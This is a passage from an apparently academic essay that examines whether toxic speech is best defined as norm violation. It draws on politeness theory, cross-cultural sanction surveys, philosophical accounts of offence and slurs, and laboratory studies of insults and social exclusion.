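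Garfinkel's exercise can't show which of the two mattered more. As Harvey points out, breaching experiments lack the controls of a classic experiment, and Garfinkel used them to expose shared assumptions, not to prove causes. They show that a harmless violation can upset people, but not how often it does or how much of the distress comes from the violation itself.

### How much politeness a remark needs

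In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned Goffman's idea of face into a model of how people choose their words. They divided face into *positive face*, the desire for other people's approval, and *negative face*, the desire to be free from imposition. A *face-threatening act* goes against one of these desires. Criticism mainly threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face.

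Brown and Levinson held that speakers judge how serious such an act is by adding three factors:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture. The greater the weight, the more cautious the speaker should be. eLanguages' *social interaction and face* illustrates the options with someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. The bluntest option is "Give me some money!" A friendly appeal that begins "Be a pal" is more cautious, and an apologetic request to borrow money until tomorrow is more cautious still. The person could also mention having forgotten to go to the bank and hope someone takes the hint. The safest option is to walk home without asking.

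Suppose an employee notices that the totals in a colleague's report are wrong. The numbers below are invented, and each factor is rated from 1 to 5.

| Who criticises whom | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to a friend at work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Employee to the department head | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Department head to the employee | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With a weight of 4, "your totals are off, genius" may be fine. With a weight of 11, the employee should say something like "I may have misread this, but could the totals need another look?" The department head would probably find the first version insolent. The formula describes what a norm of communication might require more precisely than the phrase "accepted norms" does. It also uses information that a text-only classifier lacks, since neither D nor P appears in the message.

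Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness also helps explain Garfinkel's results. A son is close to his mother, and taking a snack is a tiny imposition, so a formal request is far more cautious than it needs to be. They point out that excessive politeness can suggest that the speaker sees more distance, or a larger imposition, than the hearer did. The mother therefore has some reason to wonder what has gone wrong.

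The third row of the table shows a problem with using the formula to measure toxicity. The same criticism weighs less when the department head makes it, because the employee has little power over the head. The formula sensibly predicts how carefully people speak, but it is a bad guide to harm. The employee could lose a promotion if the head thinks little of them, while the head can probably ignore what the employee thinks. Goffman quotes a British civil servant's somewhat cynical explanation that the importance of feelings depends on the importance of the person who has them. If accepted norms protect powerful people's feelings most, then under a definition based on those norms, the employee's words will more readily count as rude than the head's. Requiring stress doesn't fix this if the head has broken no accepted norm, though the 2026 wording helps the employee as it helps the intern with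 the flirtatious manager.

Social distance creates a similar difficulty. The formula gives a low weight to criticism between close friends, who can usually be blunt without causing offense. But a contemptuous remark from a close friend may hurt much more than one from a stranger.

### Do the same rules hold everywhere?

Brown and Levinson claimed that the principles of politeness are universal, based on evidence from English, Tamil (spoken in southern India) and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico). Although two of these languages are non-Western, critics argue that Brown and Levinson's idea of face was purely Western. Lim reports in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that the claim to universality drew more dissent than anything else in the model.

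In 1988, the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto used Japanese to challenge Brown and Levinson's model of politeness, which treats a request as an imposition. On meeting someone, Japanese speakers often use a phrase that literally asks the other person to treat them well. The hearer takes this request as a courtesy because it acknowledges their higher position. Japanese speakers must also choose a level of politeness even to say "today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face. Matsumoto concluded that Japanese politeness has more to do with acknowledging one's place in a group than with leaving individuals alone.

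This is a serious objection to treating freedom from imposition as a basic want everywhere. Rudick and Dick McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, also review challenges to Brown and Levinson's use of Goffman's concept of face and their emphasis on speakers' intentions. The formula can still be used in a more modest form, because Brown and Levinson already let R vary between cultures. A developer could estimate all three factors separately for each community, but would still need a way to account for a person's place in the group where that matters more than imposition.

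Linguists disagree about how to define politeness, just as computer scientists disagree about how to define toxicity. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes the linguists' disagreement to a constant tension between what is universal about politeness and what is specific to each language. The norm-violation definition of toxicity handles the same tension by using one general formula and letting each community supply the norms.

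### Culpeper's account of impoliteness

Brown and Levinson mainly studied how people avoid giving offence, and the linguist Jonathan Culpeper reversed their strategies in "Towards an Anatomy of Impoliteness" (1996) to describe how people give it. A speaker can attack someone's positive face by calling them names or excluding them, or their negative face by threatening or belittling them. A speaker can also be insincerely polite, as in sarcasm, or withhold politeness where people expect it. If someone spends a weekend fixing another member's code and gets no thanks, a detector can't catch the offence because there is no message to score.

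Culpeper's book *Impoliteness* (2011) defines impoliteness as a negative attitude towards behaviour in a particular context. People take this attitude when the behaviour conflicts with how they expect it to be, want it to be or think it ought to be. The behaviour must also have emotional consequences for someone, or people must presume that it does. This closely resembles the norm-violation definition that Berezin and colleagues proposed 12 years later, which also combines a failure to meet some standard with an emotional effect.

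The main difference is that Culpeper's definition also includes what people *want*. It can therefore cover mocking a child's stammer at a school that considers this fine, even if the child has come to accept the school's view, because the child still doesn't want to be mocked. But it could also cover a polite "no" to a marriage proposal, which people don't want to hear either, and it would be odd to call that impolite. Berezin and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a norm violation, but their definition may then leave out the child.

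### Sanctions as a measure of severity

Berezin and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers can judge how severe a violation is by the sanctions it draws, because people react more harshly to worse violations. These sanctions range from reproach or gossip to exclusion from the group.

The best evidence for this is *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Participants considered ten scenarios, such as someone singing in a library, listening to music on headphones at a funeral or using up a shared resource. For each one, they rated how appropriate the behaviour was on a six-point scale. They then rated four responses: making an angry remark to the person, gossiping about them, avoiding them in future and doing nothing.

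Almost everywhere, the less appropriate people found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found punishing it. The correlation between the two ratings, calculated across the ten scenarios within each country, averaged −0.77 for an angry remark, −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoiding the person. For doing nothing it averaged 0.57, so people found inaction more acceptable when the behaviour was less serious. Within a country, the sanctions people approve of are therefore a reasonable guide to how bad they think a violation is.

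People rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response to a norm violation in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. Gossip tended to be less acceptable in countries where physical confrontation was more acceptable, with a correlation of −0.72, and more acceptable in richer countries. This makes countries harder to compare, because the violator, and any researcher reading a public thread, may never learn of the gossip. If members of one forum scold an offender in the thread and members of another complain in private messages, the same insult will look worse on the first forum.

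The study has other limits as a guide to online speech. The scenarios were hypothetical, the samples came from cities with universities, and participants were never asked to judge an insult itself. Participants reported using the sanctions they approved of, but the correlations between countries' approval and reported use were moderate, from 0.40 to 0.60. A harsh response can also break a norm, so a furious reply may be evidence of a violation, a new violation or both. For this reason, half of the scenarios described sanctions, such as reprimanding a rude person or attacking a man who had insulted one's mother.

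*Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (2024) used the same survey and found that these two emotions influenced how appropriate people thought a sanction was, especially in societies that value individual autonomy. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, studied 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants felt more discomfort at uncivil behaviour than British participants and were more inclined to do something about it. This supports using sanctions as a sign of stress. But the stronger reaction in China came from a difference between the people reacting, so it doesn't show that the behaviour itself was worse.

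### When nobody objects

Objections are least reliable as a gauge of a group's norms when people stay silent about violations they mind. In a 1986 study by Stanley Milgram and colleagues, assistants pushed into 129 queues in New York. When one intruder pushed in, someone objected in 54% of the queues. When two more assistants stood behind the intruder and said nothing, someone objected in 5%. The intruder broke the same rule each time, but the people further back may have thought objecting was someone else's job. On a forum, an insult that the first few readers ignore may go unchallenged for the same reason.

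Fear can also keep people silent. Culpeper's 1996 article analyses the training of army recruits, whose sergeants insult them at length. He argues that powerful people are freer to be impolite because they can stop others from answering back and threaten worse if they do. A researcher who judged the insults by the recruits' replies would conclude that they were mild. This is especially misleading because, as Goffman's work suggests, people in someone else's power tend to care a great deal about what that person thinks of them. Those who suffer most from an insult may therefore also be the least able to object.

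A group can disapprove of something for a long time without punishing it. In *Outsiders*, Becker retells a case that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski recorded in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. A young man had broken a strict rule by having a relationship with his cousin. People knew and disapproved but did nothing. Then the girl's rejected suitor denounced him in public, and the young man killed himself. A researcher who judged the violation by its sanctions would have rated it as trivial before the accusation and extremely serious afterward, although the violation itself was no worse.

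Staying silent about toxic speech can help the offender. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* (2021) found that sanctions can stop observers from seeing a norm violator as more powerful. Someone who insults others without being sanctioned may therefore gain standing, which makes the next person less willing to object. Sanctions would then become rarer as the problem got worse.

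Harsh sanctions can be just as misleading. A police officer who reports a colleague's brutality may lose every friend on the force, and a forum's users may punish an unpopular member for a remark they would forgive from anyone else. As in Becker's point about selective enforcement, the reaction depends partly on who broke the rule.

A norm can exist without sanctions, because people can hold the expectations that Bicchieri describes without voicing them. Researchers can ask people about those expectations directly. Eriksson and colleagues could test whether sanctions increase with the severity of the behaviour only because they asked people to rate the behaviour separately from the responses to it. If researchers privately asked forum members to rate messages in the same way, a recruit or an intern could call a message unacceptable without confronting the sender.

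## Offence and slurs as broken rules in philosophy

When researchers privately ask people whether a message is acceptable, people may answer by the group's rules or their own, and Berezin and colleagues don't specify which answer counts. Philosophers who study taking offence have had to be more definite. Philosophers who study slurs disagree about whether breaking a rule is what makes a word offensive.

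### Taking offence at a broken rule

Liu (2021), in *Toward a Theory of Offense*, starts from the simple idea that people take offence when they feel someone has disrespected them. This can't be the whole story, because men take offence at sexist remarks about women, and people who aren't Jewish take offence at antisemitic speeches. Liu concludes that offence relates a person and an act to a third thing, a norm. In Liu's "violated norm theory", a person *p* takes offence at someone else's act *A* only if:

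1. *p* endorses some norm *M*, and
2. *p* judges *A* to be a violation of *M*.

Liu uses "endorse" to mean approving of a norm in one's own mind, and signing a petition for gender equality isn't enough by itself. The norm can be any possible rule, even one that no society has ever followed, so a woman in a thoroughly patriarchal country can take offence at a breach of gender equality. Bicchieri's social norms, by contrast, exist only where a group shares them. The "accepted morality" in the 2023 definition of toxicity sounds like Bicchieri's kind of norm, while the 2026 formula, which gives each reader a separate set of norms, is closer to Liu's.

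The second condition requires only a judgement that a rule was broken, and that judgement may be wrong. In one of Liu's examples, someone asks a Chinese friend "Do you have a car?" as a kind offer of a lift, but the friend takes the question as a hint that Chinese people are too poor to own one. The friend also needn't be able to say which rule seems to have been broken, just as drivers can tell that something is wrong with a car without knowing which part has failed.

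Both conditions are necessary, but Liu doesn't claim that together they are sufficient. People sometimes laugh at a joke they consider morally objectionable. Liu suggests that the more weakly someone endorses a norm, the worse a violation must be to offend them. This supports the 2026 definition's requirement of stress or disruption. If researchers asked people only whether a message broke a rule, they would count many messages that bothered nobody.

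Offence also doesn't need a victim, though Liu thinks anger does. Liu imagines a coffee lover who takes offence at someone for adding too much milk and sugar. The drinker enjoys the coffee and the coffee lover doesn't have to taste it, so it's hard to say who has been harmed. If people can take offence this easily, a definition of toxicity based on perceived violations will include some trivial complaints, as long as the people making them are upset enough.

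### Which offence is justified

Liu answers silly complaints by distinguishing *fitting* offence from *apt* offence. Offence is fitting if the act really violated a norm that the offended person endorses, and apt if there is good reason to feel it. A white supremacist's offence at racial justice may be fitting, since racial justice violates a racist norm, but it isn't apt.

Liu argues that offence is apt only if the norm is *universalizable*, which means that both the offended person and the offender can have reasons to accept it, even if the offender doesn't. Liu describes meeting a drunk student who asked for Liu's name, heard a Chinese one, and bowed with a greeting in Japanese. That student had reason to accept racial equality, if only because he wouldn't want to live in a society that discriminated against him. Other people have no such reason to accept the coffee lover's rule, which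 is a matter of taste.

Universalizability could help moderators decide which perceived violations deserve a response. A manager who flirts with an intern has a reason to accept the intern's rule against flirting if the manager wouldn't want unwelcome advances from a superior. But a man who mentions his husband on a cooking forum has no obvious reason to accept the rule of a reader who objects.

However, Liu's treatment of religious rules shows how hard the test is to apply. If a host serves a guest food that the guest's religion forbids, the guest's offence seems apt, even though an unbelieving host has no reason to accept the religion's rule. Liu replies that the host has broken a second rule, against offering people food their religion forbids. Liu considers this rule universalizable because the host wouldn't want to be treated that way either.

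This seems right about the dinner, but almost any complaint can take the same form. The reader on the cooking forum could propose a rule that nobody should mention what another person's religion condemns. Universalizability doesn't supply the sensible distinction between the two cases, which is that the host asks the guest to eat something, while the man with the husband asks nothing of the reader. The result of the test depends on how broadly someone decides to state the rule. Moderators can therefore use the test to argue about policy, but not as a measurement.

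Even apt offence doesn't settle what a moderator should do. Liu describes protesters from a marginalised group who swear at white supremacists. The white supremacists' offence may be apt, because nobody should have to put up with obscenity, but Liu doubts that the protesters do wrong.

Lack of intent excuses only some offences. In Liu's classification, an act can offend directly, as bullying does, through a message, as when a bystander laughs at the bullying, or through its consequences, as when a kind question makes the victim relive it. "I didn't mean it" is a good excuse only for the bystander, who may have laughed because someone was tickling him and so sent no message about the bullying. The kind question still breaks a norm against traumatising victims. Under the 2026 definition, it would be toxic for a victim who saw it that way, though few moderators would want to punish the person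 who asked.

### Offence as a defence of one's standing

Emily McTernan, in *On Taking Offence* (2023), ties offence to social standing rather than to norms in general. Bennett (2024), in *Should I get angry*, quotes her three conditions. The offended person perceives an act as an affront to her social standing as she understands it. She therefore feels estranged, even if only briefly, from the person who did it, and so tends to act in ways that express withdrawal.

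The Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?* reports a talk in which McTernan described a professor who joked to a conference of science journalists about his "trouble with girls", who he said fall in love and cry when criticised. McTernan argues that a woman who takes offence at this is rejecting the way he has treated her, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss her reaction as hurt feelings. A confident senior scientist could take offence calmly, so offence in McTernan's sense can occur without stress, and a detector that relied on signs of stress would miss it.

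McTernan's idea of standing is close to Goffman's idea of face. Her view of offence is narrower than Liu's. She thinks people who take offence at a slight to a group they have no connection with are mistaken about the object of their offence and should feel indignation instead. The coffee lover who takes offence at someone else's milk and sugar is presumably mistaken too, unless the other person's choice lowers the coffee lover's standing.

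A person's standing, like their face, can suffer even when nobody has broken a rule, as in the example of the electrician and the courteous inspector. A definition of toxic speech as an attack on standing would need to distinguish the inspector from someone who mocks the electrician's wiring. The obvious way is to ask which of them broke a rule about how people may treat one another. So even if standing explains the hurt, norms may still be needed to identify the speech that people have grounds to complain about.

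McTernan and Liu also seem to disagree about excuses. McTernan thinks that speakers who apologise by insisting they meant no offence make matters worse, because they show that they haven't understood the affront and shift blame to the listener. But both views are plausible because their examples differ. The professor's joke conveyed something about women whatever he intended, while the tickled bystander's laugh conveyed nothing.

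Bennett's main objection is that McTernan's description of offence would be just as convincing as a description of anger. McTernan distinguishes the two by saying that angry people attack while offended people withdraw. She adds that offence suits slights too minor for anger and demands less of the offended person. Bennett replies that mild irritation, which is closer to anger than to withdrawal, also suits minor slights. He also describes an aggressive man in a pub who is offended because he thinks a stranger has stared at him, and who goes over to confront the stranger. Bennett considers it a practical advantage that offence is less demanding, but says this doesn't show that the situation merits offence rather than anger.

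Bennett tries to fill the gap by asking what withdrawal means. Kneeling in church expresses reverence because the worshipper's low position symbolises being lower than God. He suggests that withdrawing from someone similarly treats them as a fellow member of a community who has broken some of its basic terms. The offended person marks this by temporarily withholding some of the recognition that members owe each other.

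If Bennett is right, leaving a discussion can be a fitting response to a broken rule, as well as a loss to the person who leaves. This is a reason to combine norms with withdrawal, as Perspective's definition and the 2026 one do. But Bennett's view covers only the basic moral terms of a community, not every rule of communication. For example, someone who posts a recipe in the wrong thread breaks a rule but gives no one a reason to withdraw.

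Liu and McTernan both treat a judgement or perception as central to offence. In 2023, the philosopher Andrew Sneddon challenged accounts that make offence largely a matter of thought. He describes a typical experience of offence as a negative feeling that a person interprets as a response to something offensive. One of his examples is *Piss Christ*, a photograph of a crucifix in yellow liquid. Viewers can learn from the title and other sources that the liquid is the artist's urine, and urinating on something is a conventional way to disrespect it.

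Sneddon's account suggests a problem for measurement. If a reader can feel bad first and interpret the feeling afterwards, the stress may cause the perceived violation rather than result from it. Someone who reads an ordinary comment at the end of a terrible day may feel annoyed and then decide that the comment was rude. A questionnaire would record the same perceived violation and stress as if the comment had caused both.

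### Slurs as prohibited words

Slurs are words that denigrate people purely for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Most philosophers have assumed that slurs offend because of what they mean. Some philosophers avoid printing real slurs by using "mudblood", an insult in the Harry Potter novels for a wizard whose parents aren't wizards.

Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that the insult isn't part of a slur's meaning. If it were, "I love mudbloods, they're my favourite wizards" should sound like a contradiction, as "it lasted two weeks, but not a fortnight" does. The sentence about mudbloods makes sense, yet it would still offend with a real slur in place of "mudblood". Any particular insulting content that a theory proposes will face the same difficulty. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*,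 describes the objection as a charge that the proposed content is too specific to cover every competent use of a slur as a weapon.

Quotation is also a problem for theories based on meaning. Putting a word in quotation marks normally makes its meaning irrelevant. Someone who says that "ouch" means ouch isn't expressing pain. But a sentence that quotes a slur to say it has eight letters can still offend people, even though it describes only the spelling.

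In two 2013 papers, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that saying one violates the prohibition. This view, called prohibitionism, is the purest form of the idea that toxicity is norm violation, applied to single words.

Prohibitionism easily explains why quoted slurs offend, because a ban on a word can cover every use of it. In *Pejorative Tone*, Lepore and Stone compare slurs with swearing. If a child repeats a swear word while reporting that an aunt used it, a parent may well reply that the child shouldn't say it either. Prohibitionism can also explain why two slurs for the same group differ in force, although dictionaries define them almost identically. Anderson and Lepore attribute the difference to how successful the campaign against each word has been.

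Lepore and Stone don't think a ban on a word needs any justification beyond the wishes of the people it concerns. What others call a group is an important part of its culture, so its members have a right to decide which names are acceptable. Lepore and Stone admit that one of them doubted whether this could explain the pain slurs cause. Then he remembered that he had once considered being called "Matt" instead of "Matthew" the gravest of insults.

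If prohibitionism were true, slurs would be excellent evidence for Berezin and colleagues' causal claim. A slur would offend only because using it broke a rule, and without the rule it would be as harmless as any other name.

### Whether the ban or the offence came first

Critics of prohibitionism, the view that slurs are offensive because they are banned, reply that people ban words because something is already wrong with them. Lepore, who had defended prohibitionism, later conceded in *Inflammatory Language* (2024) that it seems to get the order backwards, since slurs are taboo because they are offensive.

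He also points out that many prohibited words don't offend in the way slurs do. Jewish tradition forbids speaking the name of God because God is sacred, and people once avoided naming the devil for fear that he would appear. The Russian Empire banned Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian in the nineteenth century, and nobody felt insulted when people went on speaking them. A ban alone therefore doesn't make a word offend as a slur does.

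The same reasoning counts against the claim that toxic speech causes stress *by* breaking norms. Broken norms vary as much as broken word bans do, and most cause far less distress than a slur. Something besides the violation itself must explain the difference.

Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, distinguishes three grounds for offence: the speaker's intention, the inappropriateness of what they say, and its associations. Breaking a taboo falls under inappropriateness, which alone justifies only shallow offence, as when a child tries out a swear word at dinner. The deep offence of a slur comes from its association with abhorrent attitudes or practices. On this view, the norm-violation definition correctly classifies slurs as toxic but may not explain why they are worse than swearing.

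Bolinger also gives an example in which people objected to how a dictionary defined a slur, rather than to the word's appearance in it. In 1998, the Merriam-Webster dictionary's first definition of the most notorious slur for Black people was "a black person", followed by a note that people usually found the word offensive. Many readers, including the civil rights organisation NAACP, thought that the definition endorsed applying the slur to Black people. One critic wanted the definition to explain that people use the word to dehumanise and oppress, and didn't ask the dictionary to remove it. A strict ban on the word would have ruled out even the entry this critic wanted.

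### What a choice of word signals

Bolinger's own theory, the contrastive choice account, explains the offence by what a speaker's choice of word reveals. Suppose everyone in a language community knows that two expressions refer to the same thing but only one is associated with a certain attitude. A speaker who knows this too, and is free to use either, signals that they share the attitude by choosing the expression associated with it. For example, a man in polite company who calls his mother "my old lady" when he could have said "my mother" signals disrespect for her.

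Slurs work the same way, except that φ is contempt or something worse. The signal is strongest when nearly everyone who uses the word shares the attitude. Two slurs for the same group can differ in force because people associate them with different attitudes, from mild disdain to a wish to kill. The account also covers rudeness that involves no bad words. If someone addresses a lover by title and surname, the words are polite, but the choice suggests the relationship has become distant. This resembles the excessive politeness that upset the families of Garfinkel's students.

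For Bolinger, the important norms are shared expectations about which word people use and what each choice signals. A detector would need information about what else the speaker could have said and whether the speaker was free to choose, since someone who has to repeat a threat word for word in court is not.

Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, objects that accounts like this overstate the importance of neutral alternatives. Bolinger anticipates one version of the problem by imagining a language whose only word for some group is contemptuous. Its speakers can't signal anything by choosing that word over another. Bolinger replies that the offence must then come from something else, such as knowing that the speaker belongs to a community where everyone despises the group. The reply is consistent, but it means that a name can offend without any contrast with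 an alternative. The account also requires everyone to know what a word is associated with. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger considers cases where some speakers insist that a term isn't derogatory while others in the same community treat it as a slur.

Perhaps Bolinger's most useful idea for defining toxicity is to separate three questions about offence: whether someone takes it (*actual*), whether it makes sense given the hearer's evidence (*rational*), and whether it is morally justified (*warranted*). How much offence is rational depends on how bad the associated attitude is and how confident the hearer is that the speaker shares it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an American on a British forum rates the attitude behind the slur "fag" as 8 out of 10 and is 90% sure that a smoker who mentions a "fag break" shares it. The rational level of offence is 8 × 0.9, or 7.2. When someone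 explains that the word means a cigarette, the American's confidence may fall to 5%, lowering the level to 0.4.

The American's first reaction was therefore actual and rational but not warranted. The 2026 definition can't make this distinction, but Berezin and colleagues could keep their measure of perceived toxicity and add a second judgement about whether the perception was rational.

Liu thinks that prohibitionism and Bolinger's account are each right about a different kind of offence. If someone on television mentions a slur without any racist intention, viewers may take direct offence at the broken social norm. If a racist chooses the word to express contempt, viewers take offence at the message. This compromise sensibly describes why people react, but it doesn't answer the objection about order. The norm against mentioning the word on television presumably exists because of how racists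 have used it.

### Sounds and histories

Stojnić and Lepore reject both explanations. They argue that a slur's sting belongs to its *articulations*, meaning its particular sounds and spellings. These trigger a loose cluster of negative associations, which come from history, culture and psychology and vary from person to person.

Their main evidence is that the offence spreads to words that only sound or look like slurs. In one case, an instructor explained that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that" as a filler. The word sounds like a slur for Black people, and some students were outraged, even though the instructor had announced the word and its language beforehand. In Australia, the doughnut company Krispy Kreme replaced two letters of "congratulations" with doughnuts, which accidentally made part of the word look like a slur. The company withdrew the advertisement and apologised.

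Stojnić and Lepore also describe cases where one word has both offensive and inoffensive forms. In Chinese, the name of the Yao people used to be offensive when written with a character containing the sign for "beast", but not when written with other characters pronounced the same way, so neither the word nor its meaning can explain the difference. In English, replacing some of a slur's letters with asterisks makes it less offensive, though readers still recognise the word.

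Oddly, this view implies that a crude toxicity detector that searches for strings of letters would be quite good at finding words that upset people, including words that only resemble slurs by accident, but couldn't tell whether anyone had done something wrong. The norm-violation definition instead depends on a violation, actual or perceived. By most standards, the instructor in the Mandarin lesson broke no accepted norm, so the lesson wasn't toxic under the 2023 wording. Under the 2026 wording, it was toxic for any student who felt stress and perceived a violation. If a student was upset but knew that the instructor had done nothing wrong, the lesson wasn't toxic for that student under either wording.

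Public outrage is fairly weak evidence for such a reflex, though, since it doesn't show what people felt when they first heard the word. The students may have thought the instructor should have picked another example, which would be a perceived violation. The reaction to an old English word for "stingy", which resembles the same slur but has a separate origin, also has another explanation. Stojnić and Lepore quote a writer who thinks only someone trying to be obnoxious would use it now, which is Bolinger's point about choosing one word when others are available.

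Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, suggests that a sound stings because people recognise an offensive word, and she attributes the word's offensiveness to its history. A slur is typically a name the group didn't choose, given to it by others in a context of oppression and used by people who support that oppression or want to restore it. How much the word hurts depends largely on whether the oppression continues or people want it back. Antony takes this idea from Anderson and Lepore but drops the other part of their account, the word's prohibition.

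She gives several cases where recognising the word matters more than hearing the sound. Hermione would probably feel much the same if someone told her that Draco had called her "a you-know-what", even though she never heard the slur itself. Members of a group can also use a reclaimed slur among themselves without insult, but an outsider who pronounces it identically still offends.

Antony tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom a New York police officer stopped for lighting his pipe on the way out of a subway station. The officer said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone get away with it. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer misheard the name as an obscenity and took him to the police station, where a colleague had to explain Kant's ethics to secure his release. Antony suggests that the officer might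 have just chuckled if he had known which word he was hearing.

Neither side has settled the matter with these examples. Antony relies partly on what a fictional character would feel, while Stojnić and Lepore rely on public incidents with several possible causes. The views may also be compatible. A familiar sound could produce an immediate jolt, and learning which word the speaker meant could then strengthen or remove the feeling. Antony accepts that some associations bypass reasoning, and argues only that people can recognise a word too fast to notice that they have done so.

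If slurs get their power from history, the norm against them is a response to the harm and a useful sign of it, but not its original source. The norm can still add to the offence, because once everyone knows that a word is forbidden, someone who says it anyway also shows disregard for the people who asked others to stop.

History can also make a word a slur without the speaker's knowledge. Antony recalls a neighbour who, in front of her Jewish husband, used a verb formed from "Jew" to mean haggling over a price. The neighbour apologised profusely and said he had never connected the verb with Jews, and she believed him. Bolinger would say that offence at an ignorant use like this is rational but not warranted, unless the speaker should have known better. Antony's point is about language rather than blame, though she adds that people eventually become responsible for knowing which words are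 slurs.

### Slurs that offend nobody present

Slurs don't always cause offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a speaker who uses one at a Ku Klux Klan rally, where the word derogates Black people although none are there to hear it. The slur can also encourage the audience to think of them in destructive ways. *No Harm, Still Foul* argues that bigots who use slurs among themselves seem to do something morally objectionable even when bad effects are unlikely.

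Prohibitionism has trouble with these cases, since the people at the rally don't accept the ban. Antony's account does better, because the word has the same history wherever people say it. Under the norm-violation definition, the slur isn't toxic to the audience at the rally, just as the paragraph about taking away an ethnic group's right to vote isn't toxic on a forum that welcomes it.

Berezin and colleagues could instead ask how Black readers would react to a transcript. This would give a more sensible result and is probably what most moderators would want to know. But it would measure a reaction that nobody at the rally had, and someone would first have to decide that absent people's reactions should count. Antony's history of a word gives one reason to choose Black readers, since the word was made to keep their group down.

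## Whether the broken norm is what does the harm

Philosophers disagree about whether slurs offend because they are banned or whether the offence came first, and the same question applies to toxic speech in general. A cruel remark may hurt because it breaks a rule, or people may have made the rule because such remarks hurt. To find out, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same words with and without a rule against them. Hardly anyone has done exactly that, but several experiments come close.

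### Reactions to insults in the laboratory

Struiksma and colleagues attached electrodes to the scalps and fingers of 79 female students at Utrecht University and showed them 540 short sentences over about 70 minutes. A third were insults such as "Linda is horrible", a third were compliments and a third were neutral statements such as "Linda is Dutch". Half of each kind used the participant's own name and half used another woman's. The instructions attributed the remarks to three fictional men. Each sentence appeared nine times.

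Insults produced a larger brain response than compliments between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the key word appeared. Researchers usually take this response as a sign that something has caught a person's attention. The difference was as large at the end of the session as at the start, and as large for the other woman's name as for the participant's own. A later response, which suggests more deliberate processing, was also larger for insults at first, but that difference had disappeared by the final third of the session. Skin conductance was no higher for insults than for compliments, and was highest for the neutral sentences. Struiksma and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they suggest that some of the neutral sentences, such as "Linda is a person", are odd things to say.

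They attribute the early response to the words themselves. People have heard a word like "liar" in so many unpleasant moments that it attracts their attention even on a laboratory screen, with no real speaker. If so, the response doesn't require anyone to break a rule at that moment. It also doesn't reflect a threat to the reader's reputation, since insults to another woman produced it just as strongly. The experiment can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the broken rule, because every insult combined a nasty word with a breach of the rule against insulting people. A sentence such as "the weather is horrible", which contains a nasty word but wrongs nobody, would have been a useful comparison.

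Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) cite this experiment in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* as evidence that witnessing harm to others can cause stress. Participants paid attention to insults about the other woman, but those insults made them sweat no more than compliments did, so the experiment is poor evidence that the insults stressed them.

An older study, on which Struiksma and colleagues modelled their predictions, better separates a statement's content from the violation. Van Berkum and colleagues (2009) recorded the brain responses of strict Christians and non-Christians as they read statements on moral questions such as euthanasia. A word that made a statement objectionable to one group made it acceptable to the other, so the same words violated the values of only some readers. Objectionable words produced a distinct response within about a quarter of a second,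 so a clash with a reader's own values is enough to catch attention, whatever the words are. But the readers personally endorsed these norms, which may differ from the accepted norms of a group, and a response that shows attention doesn't establish that the words caused stress.

An experiment with recorded laughter counts against the norm account. As The Psychologist describes, Otten and colleagues followed some of their insults and compliments with the words "and they feel the same way" and two seconds of laughter. The laughter strengthened the insults' effect on a brain response that researchers associate with emotional processing. Bystanders who laugh at an insult suggest that the group permits it, so if the broken norm caused the hurt, their laughter should reduce it. The result is easier to explain if insults hurt by lowering someone's standing, because the laughter makes several people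 seem to agree with the insult. It isn't decisive, because the target may think that the bystanders also broke a norm by laughing.

### Exclusion and "social pain"

Berezin and colleagues also cite research on "social pain", the idea that the brain responds to rejection in some of the ways it responds to physical injury. In the best-known experiment, *Does Rejection Hurt?* (2003), Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams scanned the brains of 13 people as they played Cyberball, a computer game of catch. The participants believed they were playing with two other people, who eventually stopped throwing them the ball. Activity rose in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to physical pain, and it rose most in the people who reported the most distress.

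Later studies cast doubt on the comparison with physical pain. In 2006, Leah Somerville and colleagues told participants whether strangers who saw their photograph had liked them. The dorsal region responded to unexpected feedback, whether or not it was welcome, while a neighbouring region responded differently to acceptance and rejection. Woo and colleagues (2014) scanned people after a recent unwanted break-up, both while they looked at a photograph of their former partner and while they felt painful heat. The two experiences activated some of the same regions, but a computer program could tell them apart by the pattern of activity within those regions. A 2021 analysis that pooled more than 50 Cyberball studies did not find reliable activity in the dorsal region. These findings don't cast doubt on the distress of people who are left out, but they do mean that a brain scan can't establish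 that rejection hurts in the way a burn does.

Variations on Cyberball test the causal claim better than the scans do, because they remove the broken norm. In the 2003 experiment, participants first watched the other two play, believing that a technical fault was keeping them out. Activity in the dorsal region was higher than when they were included, although nobody had snubbed them. In 2004, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson told some participants that the other players were computers, or that these players were people following a script. Being left out still lowered participants' self-esteem and sense of belonging.

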